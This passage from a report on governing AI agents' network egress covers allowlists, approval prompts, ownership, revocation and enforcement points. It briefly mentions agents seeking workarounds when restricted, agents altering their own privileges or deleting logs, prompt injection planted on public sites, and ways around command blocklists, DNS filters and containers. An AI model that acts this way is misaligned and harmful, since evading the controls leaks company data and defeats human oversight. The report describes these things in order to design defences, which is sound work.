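| Check a payment at the finance host | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Look up a vendor at the vendor host | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Upload a file to the link in the document | Succeeds, and the log records a breach of the policy | Fails |
| Contact an unexpected address through a new software library | Succeeds, and the log records a breach of the policy | Fails |
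| Send payroll data to the vendor host | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row is not in Imam's walkthrough, but it follows from the rules, which check only the host. Foundry also permits the connections the platform requires, so denying by default does not block all of the agent's connections.

The policy file is easy to misread because it contains two settings called "mode". The outer one, for the wider content-safety policy, is set to "Blocking", while the one for network traffic is set to "Audit". Someone who read only as far as "Blocking" would conclude that the upload link was blocked, when in fact the upload would have gone through.

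Observe-only mode can reveal destinations the author forgot. Imam recommends a test project with destinations that the company controls, which is sensible because nothing confidential is at stake if the agent follows the link. The trial should include the rarer parts of the job. An invoice agent may contact a currency service only for foreign suppliers, or a tax system only at the end of a quarter, so a week of ordinary invoices would reveal neither.

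The author then corrects the list, which takes judgement because the log will include places the agent had no need to visit. If the author allows every host in the log, the upload link goes on the list too. Each addition should have a reason based on the task.

OpenShell, by contrast, blocks from the start. In NVIDIA's procedure, the administrator starts the agent with an initial policy, watches the log for denied requests, edits the policy, loads it and checks that the new version is in force, then repeats the cycle. A trial option prints the combined policy before anything changes. OpenShell's "audit" setting is narrower than Microsoft's. It lets through requests that break the method or path rules for a listed host, but unlisted hosts stay blocked.

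Blocking first is safer for an agent that already handles real data, but it is slower because the agent may stop at the first missing destination and never reach the next one. The denial log can also be misleading. Anthropic's October cases showed that a model may look for another way to finish a task when it meets a restriction, so some blocked requests may be workarounds that the agent would not need if its first choice were on the list.

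Once the list is right, the administrator switches the policy to enforced mode and tests it with one request that should succeed and one that should fail. Testing only permitted requests proves very little, because they would also succeed with no policy. Finally, the administrator sets a review date and records it where someone will see it. The review should happen sooner if the agent gets a new tool or a more capable model, as the AISI case showed.

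When Imam described Foundry's outbound controls on 24 September 2026, they were still a preview that Microsoft did not intend for production use. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, listed them as generally available on 24 November. Microsoft now supports them for live systems, but this is not evidence of how well customers' policies work.

### One list for each agent, each role or the whole company

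A company with dozens of agents may prefer to write one policy for each role rather than one for each agent. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) lists permitted destinations by role for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. Agents in all three roles may contact Anthropic's API. Research and development agents may also contact GitHub's API and Linear, a project-tracking service. Operations agents may also contact the messaging services Slack and Telegram. Security audit agents may also contact the machines that run all the other agents, and an internal Google Cloud service that gives machines information about their own configuration. If the company merged the three lists, a research and development agent would gain access to every other agent's machine and to both messaging services, with no benefit to its work.

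A permanent list for the whole organisation has this drawback, because it has to include every destination that any agent needs. Google Cloud's *Configure allowed egress fully qualified domain names for data stores* explains how an administrator can set one list of permitted domains for data connectors across an organisation or a project. OpenShell has a global policy that applies to every sandbox, and it rejects changes to individual sandboxes' policies while the global one is in force. This is useful in an emergency, when an administrator wants to cut off a destination everywhere at once.

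Maiti's lists are more useful as examples of how to write a policy than as evidence that one works. The paper's summary presents them as part of a system in production, but its comparison of the fleet's successive versions shows them only in the design the company was migrating to. The latest running version, from 9 March 2026, filtered host name lookups. The two earlier versions did not restrict outbound connections. One of them had a firewall that denied everything except remote login, but that rule presumably applied only to incoming connections.

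None of the lists includes Bedrock, the Amazon service that Maiti says the agents use to reach Claude. This looks like an omission, though the new design may connect to Anthropic directly. If it doesn't, the agents would have lost access to their model as soon as the company enforced the policy. A trial in observe-only mode would have revealed the problem.

Telegram is a weak point in the list for operations agents. Anyone can open an account there, so an agent allowed to contact the host could also send data to a stranger. The design reduces this risk by keeping passwords and keys in a separate program that forwards the agent's requests. A rule naming the permitted recipients would address the risk more directly.

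One of the two difficulties Maiti reports with the lists is that addresses change. The design uses the network policies built into Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and these policies match numerical addresses, not host names. Large internet services spread their traffic over many addresses and change them often. An outdated list blocks legitimate requests and may still permit an address that now belongs to somebody else. Maiti suggests updating the list regularly or adding a component that tracks changes in the domain name system. Imam's rules match host names, so the person writing them does not have this problem.

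The other difficulty is temporary access. Agents under development often need a new destination for a short time, and Maiti mentions handling these exceptions as a challenge without describing a solution. An expiry field would help, but none of the products in the table has one, so a company has to rely on whoever approved the exception to withdraw it.

### Allow, deny, redact or ask

A policy can allow a request, deny it, redact it by removing the sensitive part and sending the rest, or hold it until a person decides.

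Redaction would suit the invoice agent if it had to send a vendor's name to an outside service but tended to include the bank details as well. It is the least developed of the four outcomes in these products. Azure sandboxes can send a request to a different destination or change its headers, the labels that accompany a web request. They can therefore remove a header that contains an internal project name, but they can't find an account number in the body of a message. OpenShell substitutes text to keep passwords from the agent. The agent holds a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real password after the request has left the sandbox, so the agent never has the password and can't leak it.

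Asking a person is more common. In NemoClaw, OpenShell intercepts any request to an unlisted destination and asks the operator to approve or deny it, according to NVIDIA's *Network Policies*. Claude Code's sandbox does much the same when a command tries to contact a new domain.

The joint guidance of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), which the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026, recommends human approval more broadly. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it calls for approval of actions "where the cost of error is high", such as resetting systems, network egress and deleting critical records.

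The advice is much more practical if people approve destinations instead of individual requests. Somebody approves the finance and vendor hosts when the company writes the policy, and the agent asks again only when it needs a new destination or is about to do something it can't undo. Taken literally, the advice would require approval for every request, which would make most agents unusable. Even the weather-forecast errand involves four destinations, and approving every request would be more work for an employee than copying the forecast by hand.

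There is also good evidence that people approve too readily when software asks them often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is ambiguous because most of the prompts are probably for harmless commands. The company's test of reviewers is more worrying because testers who reviewed commands by hand stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones (13.6%), according to Hyrax. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

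Engineers call the drop from 17% to 5% approval fatigue. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. Many of them may have been unable to tell from the prompt what a command would do. Judging a destination might be easier, or it might be harder because a host name doesn't show what data is being sent. The test covered commands in general, so it doesn't settle this.

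An automated classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline over a session. It missed the other 116, which is a reason to keep an enforced list of destinations as a second check. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used the results to justify making the classifier the default on most of its plans, though it left the feature optional for Enterprise customers.

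Showing users fewer permission prompts should help. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing, which lets the agent work freely within set limits on files and network destinations, cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work. This suggests that people do read a request when it is rare and describes something they understand, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

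Run-time approval works best as a supplement to a list of permitted destinations. The approval prompt should give the destination, the data and the reason for the request. Approval should expire when the task ends, because otherwise the list grows through hurried decisions. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. For an agent that works overnight, the safe default is to deny the request. The person who sees the prompt may not have the authority to approve a new destination for company data.

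### Agents that need the open web

A research agent is the hardest case for an allowlist. If it has to find out which suppliers make a certain valve, nobody can know in advance which websites will have the answer. Customers who use Microsoft's managed network for Foundry agents can choose either to leave the internet open or to permit only approved destinations.

Some people favour letting such an agent read widely while restricting what it can write. OpenShell's read-only setting does this for a listed host by allowing only the HTTP methods that fetch information. The incidents of 2026 lend this approach some support, since a rule against submissions would probably have stopped the malicious code, the messages to strangers and the police tip while still letting the agents look things up.

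The argument for strict lists is that reading a page also sends information out. To fetch a page, an agent sends an address, which can contain text from a document the agent has just read. An attacker who runs the site will record that text. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that any setup with outbound access can still leak whatever data the agent can read. Letting an agent read any site also exposes it to far more text written by strangers, and so to more prompt injection. A rule that permits only GET requests does not fully separate reading from writing. It blocks some harmless reading, because some sites use POST for ordinary searches, and it can let a change through, because a badly designed site may alter a record in response to a GET.

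Strict lists take a lot of work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. A research agent that can open only 20 websites will answer from those 20, and the user may not realise that a better source was out of reach. The agent should at least report which pages it failed to open. If the list is too strict, staff may also turn to an unapproved agent on a personal account.

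Even a strict list of permitted domains can leave an agent exposed to malicious instructions. *Control which domains your AI agents can access*, an Amazon Web Services guide reposted by HKU SPACE, gives Wikipedia and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow as examples of domains to permit. Members of the public write text on both sites, so an attacker could plant instructions on either. If the agent follows them, the list still limits where it can send data.

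The guide also describes blocking whole categories of site, such as social media. On its own, this is a weak compromise for an agent that holds confidential data because, like the instructions in the police case, a list of forbidden sites permits whatever its author left out.

How strictly a company limits an agent's permitted destinations should depend mainly on what else the agent can reach. An agent that works only with public material has little to leak, so the company can reasonably let it read widely but not submit anything. An agent with access to customer records should have a strict list, even if its answers get worse. None of the guides from Microsoft, NVIDIA or Anthropic gives a figure for how much useful work a strict list prevents, so a company has to find out from its own denial log and from complaints.

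When a task needs both the web and confidential data, the company can split it between two agents. The first reads the web, has no access to company data and passes its findings to the second, which has the data but can contact only a few permitted destinations. If the findings contain planted instructions and the second agent follows them, it is still limited to those destinations. Two agents cost more to build and run than one, and the protection fails if the first can see the second's files.

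The division does not hide the research questions. A series of searches about one small competitor could reveal to an outsider that the company is considering a takeover. For such work, a company could let the agent connect only to one search provider with which it has a confidentiality agreement. The agent could then read the pages it finds only if the provider also supplies their text.

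## Who decides, who approves exceptions and who answers for the result

Lists of permitted destinations change often, because companies take on new suppliers and agents gain new tools. If a company hasn't settled who may change a list, the decision falls to whoever has the administrator password.

### The decisions that need an owner

Naming one owner for each agent is necessary, but it doesn't settle who makes six separate decisions:

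- whether the agent may exist
- which destinations it may reach
- what data it may send there
- who may grant an exception
- who watches the logs
- who can cut off its access

These responsibilities call for different knowledge. A purchasing director can judge whether an agent is worth having, but probably can't tell whether a host name belongs to a supplier or to a public file-sharing service. A network engineer can identify the host, but has no basis for deciding whether the supplier should see the company's order volumes. The analyst who sees an alert at night has to be able to act without having to reach either of them.

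Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) divides the work among four groups in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Senior leaders define the permitted uses of agents, including limits on what data they can access. Product teams build, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set baseline protections and look for weaknesses, and users follow the policies and report problems.

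The framework includes an example from the accounting firm PwC Singapore, which uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use. A technology risk team advises on access rights and connected data sources, and a third team builds and maintains the system. Because the risk team's role is advisory, a company that copies this arrangement should also decide who has the final say when the risk team and the owner disagree.

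### What surveys show about ownership

The most direct evidence on who owns agent access comes from an online survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit industry body. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports the results, based on 228 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Asked who was primarily responsible for "determining how AI agents authenticate and access systems", 28% of respondents named security, 21% development or engineering, 19% IT, and 9% identity and access management teams. Another 9% reported no clear owner. Aembit, which sells access management for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

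In the survey reported in Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?*, about 77% of respondents named one of the four teams as the primary owner, so the main finding is that different companies have given the job to different teams. This doesn't support the article's claim that "At most companies, nobody knows". The 77% may still slightly overstate how many companies have settled who controls access, because a team that looks after agents' passwords and keys hasn't necessarily decided which destinations the agents may reach.

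When an agent does something unintended, 28% of respondents hold security or IT responsible, 25% development or engineering, and 18% business or product owners. Another 9% share the responsibility among teams, 6% assign it to the user who started the task, and 15% are unsure. Business owners are prominent here but not among the main owners of access, which is worrying because some of them probably answer for access that another team designed.

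Two other surveys found larger gaps, but they covered different jobs. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs) by the security research firm IANS and the recruiter Artico Search. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) covers a survey from Splunk, a Cisco-owned maker of monitoring software.

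| Survey | Who answered | The job in question | No clear owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSA, in Baron | 228 IT and security professionals | Deciding how agents get access | 9% |
| IANS and Artico, in Hinton | 514 CISOs | AI governance as a whole, at executive level | 15% to 19%, depending on company size |
| Splunk, in Palmer | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Monitoring AI | 38% |

Monitoring seems to have the weakest ownership, although part of the difference may come from who answered. CISOs know who is supposed to do a job but are less likely than engineers to know whether anyone does it. In the Splunk survey, 42% also said their main difficulty was that a different team was responsible for AI. Those companies may have an owner who doesn't work closely with the people running the systems.

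The executive who leads AI governance varies with company size. In the IANS survey, it is most often the CISO at companies with less than $1 billion in revenue (26%) and the chief information officer at those with $1 billion to $10 billion (38%). At larger companies, it is most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%), but only 73 CISOs from these companies responded, so 22% is about 16 responses.

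### Three ways to divide the authority

The main argument for giving the security team central control is that it can see the whole company. It can notice when two permissions that look harmless create a risk together, for instance when an agent that reads customer records passes its output to one that can post to the web. It isn't under pressure to meet the project's deadline, and it often already has staff on call who can block a connection at night. IMDA recommends that a central system issue and track every agent's identity, which is easier with one team in charge.

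Central control fails when approval takes too long. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes interviews that Amazon Web Services (AWS) held with 154 executives at 128 organisations, some of which still applied reviews designed for six-month IT programmes to work that takes days. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. AWS sells cloud services and benefits from quick approvals, but some employees describe the same problem. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company, quoted in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), admitted uploading company information to an AI app despite knowing the risk, and said that "blocking access doesn't work".

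A platform team, the engineers who run the shared systems that agents use, can instead keep the rules as reviewed code. The policy files sit in a repository, and anyone who wants a change proposes an edit that shows which lines would differ. Automated tests reject any rule that lacks an owner or an expiry date, or that covers too many hosts. A second engineer approves the edit, and software then installs the new version wherever the company enforces its rules. A major advantage is that the company enforces the same list the reviewers approved. The repository's history records who proposed and approved each line, and the team can restore the previous version in minutes.

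Engineers who review an agent's access rules can check that a rule is narrow and correctly written, but they are badly placed to judge whether a supplier should receive the data. The reviewer may also be a close colleague of the rule's author and want the same release to go out. Reviewing rules in a repository doesn't cover an agent whose settings exist only in a supplier's web console. A newer problem is that many coding agents can edit repositories, perhaps including the one that holds their own rules.

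A company can also let business owners accept risk within limits set by security. The person who benefits from a connection then decides on it, and usually knows the supplier and the task better than anyone in security. Most requests never join a central queue. According to a case study published by IMDA, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. The lowest levels go through a light process, the middle ones through an established impact assessment, and the higher ones through an architecture review. Markovic describes a similar scheme at the bank Bradesco, where a classification tree sorts projects by whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination leads to a risk level and a set of controls, so a manager can find out in advance what a project will require.

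Managers get the benefit of agents, but much of the loss may fall on other people, such as customers whose data leaks or an outside organisation that an agent breaks into. A department head has no right to accept those risks for them. The limits on delegation may also exist only on paper. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of 306 security executives by a company that sells identity software, 20% said they leave agents to the team that deployed them, on an ad hoc basis, which amounts to delegation without limits.

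Sharing the decisions among the business, security and the platform team looks better than leaving them all to one of the three. The business proposes each connection and accepts the risk within limits set by security, security decides anything outside those limits, and the platform team maintains the rules as code. This adds handovers, which a small company may not be able to manage. It should still have someone other than the requester approve access.

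### A responsibility table

The table shows one workable way to divide these responsibilities in a company with separate teams. The data owner is the manager who answers for a particular set of company data.

| Decision | Proposes | Decides | Carries it out | Receives notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent may exist | The team that wants it | Head of the business unit, within the uses that senior leaders permit | Platform team, which also adds it to the agent inventory | Security |
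| Which destinations it may reach | Agent owner | Head of the business unit, once security confirms that the request is within its limits | Platform team | Monitoring staff |
| What data it may send there | Agent owner | Data owner | Platform team | Security |
| Whether to grant an exception | Agent owner | Head of security, after the head of the business unit accepts the risk in writing | Platform team | Monitoring staff, internal audit |
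| Whether logged activity needs a response | An automatic alert, or any employee | Security analyst on duty | The same analyst | Agent owner |
| Whether to cut off access | Anyone | Security analyst on duty, alone | The analyst, with the platform team's help | Agent owner, head of the business unit |

The agent owner answers for the agent's purpose and access, even when someone else decides. Cutting off access is the only change that one person can decide on and carry out alone, because a mistaken shutdown usually does less harm than a delayed one. Restoring access should require both the agent owner and someone from security.

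### One request from start to finish

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing department wants its order-tracking agent to get delivery dates from a new parts supplier's API.

1. **Proposal.** The agent owner, a purchasing manager, files a short request. It names the agent, the host, the operation (reading delivery dates), the data (order numbers only), the purpose and an end date. The agent can report that something blocked its request, but it can't apply for the permission itself.
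2. **Checks.** A security reviewer confirms that the supplier controls the host and that strangers can't open accounts there to receive data. The data owner confirms that order numbers may leave the company and that the supplier's contract covers their use. The reviewer then finds a problem: the supplier issues only one kind of key, which can also cancel orders. Security's limits forbid that, so the request becomes an exception.
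3. **Approval.** The reviewer proposes two conditions. The company's proxy will pass only requests that read delivery dates, and the key will stay in a separate program where the agent can't see it. The head of purchasing accepts the remaining risk in writing. The head of security approves the exception until 31 March, when the supplier expects to offer read-only keys.
4. **Implementation.** A platform engineer edits the policy file, and a colleague compares the edit with the approval before it takes effect. They test one request for a delivery date, which should succeed, and one attempt to cancel a dummy order, which should fail.
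5. **Notice.** The agent owner learns that the connection works. The monitoring staff receive the host name and a description of normal traffic, so that a sudden burst of requests at midnight will look odd to them. Internal audit receives a copy of the exception.
6. **Expiry.** The agent owner gets a reminder two weeks before 31 March. If nobody renews the exception, a scheduled program removes the rule and the platform team cancels the key with the supplier.

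Removing the exception has to be the default at the last step, so that a busy owner can't keep it in place by ignoring the reminders. Each renewal should also need a new reason. When an exception comes up for its third renewal, security should either change the standard limits to allow it or refuse it.

If not for the problem with the key, the request would have stayed within security's limits and the head of purchasing could have approved it, perhaps within a day or two. Security should publish a target time for such requests and report how often it meets that target. In a survey of 3,600 business decision-makers by the research firm Vanson Bourne, covered by Pogorelec, 87% said AI projects need faster authorisation. Of that group, 91% also said approval, monitoring and control need to be more effective. A quick route for ordinary requests gives reviewers more time for difficult ones.

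The urgent route has to be quicker still, without becoming a way to avoid the checks. Suppose the department's usual source of delivery dates fails on a Friday evening and a production line needs parts on Monday. The business manager on duty and the security analyst on call may together approve a read-only connection to another source for 72 hours, with no personal data. The on-call platform engineer adds the rule that allows it. The full review is due on Monday, and the rule lapses that evening if the review hasn't taken place.

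If nobody can reach the analyst, the connection stays blocked and a buyer telephones the supplier. IMDA likewise recommends denying an agent's action by default when its approvers are unreachable. Security should count the urgent approvals each month. If a department needs many, it may be planning badly, or the normal process may be too slow.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means no one can complete a sensitive change alone. Accounts departments have long applied it to payments, for example by having one clerk enter a supplier's bank details and another approve the transfer. For agent access, the person who proposes a permission should not approve it, and anyone who can change a rule should not be able to alter the log.

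Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. When one agent delegates authority to another, the guidance calls for that authority to expire after a set time and for the chain of grants to be recorded. People, not agents, decide which actions need human approval. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs.

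An agent can indirectly break the rule on its own privileges. It may have permission to edit the repository that holds its policy, or to create a second agent with wider access. It may also run with an administrator's credentials. In Stojan's *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (2026), Jai Dargan, who runs the identity company Hydden, says that employees may create agents without the security team's knowledge and that some of those agents may be able to change their own access. An organisation can check for this by listing every system that can alter an agent's permissions and confirming that the agent can't write to any of them.

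People can also use an agent to do things they don't have permission to do themselves. In a hypothetical case in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, somebody outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the rights to do both, so it deletes the logs. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more permissions than they have themselves. That works as an upper limit, but most agents need far fewer permissions than their users have.

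A case study in the same framework shows how hard the line is to draw. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle internal IT tickets. The agent doesn't touch permission changes or production deployments, which belong to the riskiest tenth of tickets. But "access requests" are in the lowest tier, where the agent proposes a solution and the user confirms it without an engineer. Dayos allows this because it considers the actions fully reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. The arrangement is reasonable if a manager has already approved the access. Otherwise, the only person confirming the access is the one who wants it, and withdrawing it two weeks later won't retrieve any data that has already left the organisation.

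The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance suggests having several agents approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a person for high-risk ones. If the agents use the same model, a second agent is a less independent check than a second person, because text that fools one agent may well fool the other.

### Borrowed identities and agents without owners

These duties are hard to separate when nobody can tell which actions were the agent's. In the CSA survey, which allowed multiple answers, 43% of respondents said their agents use a shared or generic service account, 31% said agents operate under a human user's identity, and only 36% said they give an agent its own dedicated identity. An agent that runs as an employee can open everything the employee can, and its actions are logged under the employee's name. If the security team has to stop the agent quickly, it may have to lock the employee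 out too.

The CSA's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), slightly overstates the confusion. Its figure of 68% covers everyone who did not say they could distinguish agents from humans "very clearly", so it may include people who usually can. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the context or person that started them, although only 25% agreed strongly.

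IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity and tying it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The records should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. A named person with a named deputy is a better owner than a department, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is paying attention.

An agent becomes an orphan when its owner leaves or changes jobs and nobody takes over. It keeps its keys and permitted destinations, and may go on working well enough that nobody thinks about it. Many companies have no set procedure for preventing this. Digital IT News' *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security Report Released* covers another CSA survey, commissioned by the identity company Oasis Security, in which 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities.

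The simplest safeguard is to connect the agent inventory to the personnel system. When an owner resigns, the deputy takes over at once and the business unit has, say, two weeks to name a new owner. If it doesn't, the platform team suspends the agent's access, and deletes the agent later if nobody complains. Suspension comes first because an agent that seems forgotten may be doing something important, such as filing a quarterly tax return. Agents that run under an employee's account are especially awkward, because closing the account stops the agent, so a manager may ask IT to keep the account open after the employee leaves.

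Some agents exist too briefly for this procedure. Dargan points out in Stojan's article that a quarterly review will miss an agent that existed for only a minute. The person who answers for the program that creates such agents should be their owner, and each agent should receive its permissions from an approved template and lose them when it finishes.

### Agents bought from suppliers

When an organisation buys an agent, the supplier chooses the model, runs the servers and can add a tool in an ordinary software update. The customer still needs an internal owner to decide what the agent may do with company data. IMDA holds that organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for the agents' actions, and it recommends setting out each side's security and data protection obligations in the contract. It also advises customers to ask for keys limited to particular functions, a separate identity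 for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these, the customer should consider another product or keep sensitive data away from this one.

The contract should also require the supplier to give notice before adding a tool or a destination, so that the customer can review its approval. MSD limits this problem by confining agents built into bought software to the supplier's own product by default. Such an agent can summarise records in that product but can't reach MSD's other systems. This is somewhat less convenient, since much of an agent's appeal is in connecting systems that don't otherwise work together.

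### Cutting off access

Revocation means withdrawing access that an agent already has. An analyst can block the agent's traffic, disable its identity, cancel its tokens and keys, and stop the program. Revocation usually takes several of these actions because each leaves a gap on its own. Stopping the program doesn't cancel a key that an attacker has already copied, as in the Drift theft. Disabling an identity may not end an open session. Destroying the agent's machine can also destroy the evidence, so the analyst should block the traffic first and save the records before deleting anything.

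Baron reports that 49% of respondents' organisations revoke an agent's access by disabling its identity, 49% by revoking its active session tokens, 42% by shutting down the computing environment and 33% by changing access policies in real time. Another 7% have no clear way to revoke access, and only 29% of respondents were very confident that they could revoke it quickly if an agent misbehaved.

In Okta's survey, 26% of security executives said they could revoke an agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours. Among companies that rated their own governance as advanced, half said they could do it within minutes. Okta, which sells identity controls, credits investment in those controls for the difference. But Okta's definition of "advanced" includes automated, real-time access controls, so it isn't surprising that those companies reported faster revocation.

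All these figures are estimates by the people in charge, and a rehearsal would be better evidence. The security team picks a harmless agent and times how long the analyst on duty takes to cut it off completely, including any sub-agents and any keys held by outside services. The exercise is often most useful for shared accounts, because it shows what else stops working when the agent does. An analyst who expects to break the payroll run by disabling an account will hesitate to do it.

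### Security chiefs and personal liability

CISOs have reason to care about how a company divides these decisions. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 CISOs by the security company Trellix. Sixty-nine percent worry about their own liability, 92% say their accountability for insider incidents grew this year, and 74% say their board doesn't clearly understand the risk. The questions covered all insider incidents, so the worry is only partly about agents. Respondents whose companies had such incidents attributed an average of 28% of them to AI or other autonomous systems. The survey measures how CISOs feel, not how often anyone sues or dismisses them.

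Chief information security officers (CISOs) complain that they may be blamed for harm they had no power to prevent. *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (TechTarget, 2026) relays experts' advice that a CISO's authority must match their accountability. Similarly, in an IBM study described by Davison (2026) in *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales*, two-thirds of chief information officers and chief technology officers said their companies hold them accountable for AI systems they don't fully control.

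Reporting lines can make it harder for a CISO to refuse exceptions. According to IANS figures cited by Stojan, 64% of 662 CISOs report to IT leadership, so a CISO who refuses an exception for an IT project may be refusing a superior. The responsibility table gives the head of security the final decision on exceptions, but that means little if the chief information officer can overrule it informally. The CISO needs a route to the board or its risk committee for such disputes, and the company should record any decision to overrule and who made it.

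A written acceptance of risk from the business helps show who knew what. It doesn't remove the company's obligations to customers, and how far it protects a CISO in court depends on the country and the facts. Managers can also get into the habit of signing whatever the security team puts in front of them, so the form should state the likely harm in plain terms, for instance that a stolen key could let somebody cancel every open order with the supplier.

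Fear of blame can also make a CISO too cautious. Refusing every unusual request is the safest course for the CISO personally, but it pushes teams towards unapproved tools that security can't see. An agreed level of acceptable risk would give CISOs some protection when they approve a request. In Okta's survey, only 31% of respondents felt fully aligned with their board and fellow executives on what that level is. The US figure was 12%, but that is roughly five people out of about 43.

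## Where the rules are enforced and what each control can see

Once a company has approved a rule, the platform team has to choose where to apply it. A request loses detail as it moves away from the model. When the invoice agent checks whether the payment for invoice 4471 has gone out, the tool it calls receives a function name and the invoice number. By the time the request reaches the company's firewall, it consists of encrypted packets addressed to an IP address. Controls near the model can therefore apply finer rules, but an agent can avoid them more easily because it may have other tools whose requests don't pass through them.

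| Enforcement point | What it receives | What it can decide | What it cannot see | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside a tool | The function and its arguments | Whether this tool runs, and with which arguments | Requests from any other tool | Separate code in every tool |
| Sandbox | Attempts by programs inside it to open files and connections | Which files and hosts those programs can reach | Programs outside it and, usually, the contents of encrypted requests | Set-up on each machine, and some programs that won't run |
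| Container policy by IP address | Source, destination address and port | Whether packets may pass | The host name and the contents | Keeping the addresses current |
| Container policy by host name | The same, plus the answers to name lookups | Whether to permit the addresses behind a name | The path and the contents | Extra network software, sometimes a paid add-on |
| DNS filter | The name a program looks up | Whether to answer | Connections made without a lookup, and anything sent afterwards | A list to maintain |
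| Forward proxy without decryption | The requested host name and port | Whether to open the connection | The method, path and contents | A server to run, and a block on traffic that avoids it |
| Forward proxy with decryption | The whole web request | Whether to pass, change or refuse it | The purpose of the request | Certificates on every machine, and a server that handles secrets in readable form |
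| Tool gateway | The agent, user, tool and arguments | Whether to allow each tool call | What the tool server does next, and requests made without a tool server | A policy for every tool |
| Cloud or company perimeter | Packets leaving the network | Which machines may contact which addresses | Internal requests and, often, which agent sent a packet | Firewall upkeep, and coordination between teams |

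### Checks on the agent's own machine

The developer of the payment tool can make it reject anything that isn't an invoice number, which is a more precise rule than any network device could apply. But the check runs only when the agent uses that tool. If the agent can also run code, a script can contact any host, including the finance host, without triggering the check. Pirch and colleagues point out that a malicious skill may also replace a trusted tool with a different program of the same name. They recommend applying the same limits to browsing, messaging, email, shell commands and skills, because an attacker blocked on one channel will try another. Of the four agents they examined, only NemoClaw filtered the network traffic of the whole agent. IronClaw had a list of permitted addresses for some tools, and OpenClaw and Nanobot had no network filter.

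Checks on the text of a command are weaker still. An administrator can tell Claude Code to refuse a particular download program, but the rule matches only one way of writing the command. Anthropic advises adding a locked list of domains, which doesn't depend on the command's wording. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a study in which researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and had a language model look for ways around them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

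A sandbox is much harder to avoid because the operating system applies it to a program and to everything that program starts. Administrators still have to know what runs inside it. Claude Code's command sandbox doesn't cover file tools or tool servers. According to Anthropic, its list of domains also doesn't limit the agent's web-fetching tool. A company can close these gaps by running the whole agent, with its helpers, inside one container or virtual machine.

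Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the machine that hosts them, so a flaw in the kernel could let an agent escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel and can still start quickly. Anthropic cites Firecracker, which can start one in under 125 milliseconds. Anthropic also describes a set-up in which the virtual machine has no external network interface and can communicate with the outside only through a channel to a proxy on the host.

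### Network policies and name lookups

Many companies run their agents in containers managed by Kubernetes. Its basic network policies match traffic by IP address. Maiti found that these addresses change often, and a hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated websites from one address. With a policy based on host names, the network software reads the responses to the agent's DNS lookups and permits the addresses returned for allowed names. This keeps the list of permitted addresses current, but it doesn't fully separate websites that share an address.

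*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) compares how well the large cloud providers support host names in network policies. Microsoft sells the feature as an add-on for Azure and warns of possible slowdowns above roughly 1,000 requests per second from one pod (a small group of containers). Google's version handles at most 50 addresses for each host name. Amazon's standard network policy for Kubernetes doesn't support host names, so customers have to install other software or send all traffic through a proxy.

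A DNS filter works one step earlier, by answering lookups only for approved names. It is cheap and covers every program that uses the company's name server, but it doesn't stop a program from connecting to an address it already has. If the filter is absent or too permissive, a program can also send information out in the names it looks up, because those names travel to a name server that an outsider may run. Narasimha's sample policy restricts the agent's connections to a few hosts but lets it look up any name, which leaves this small channel open.

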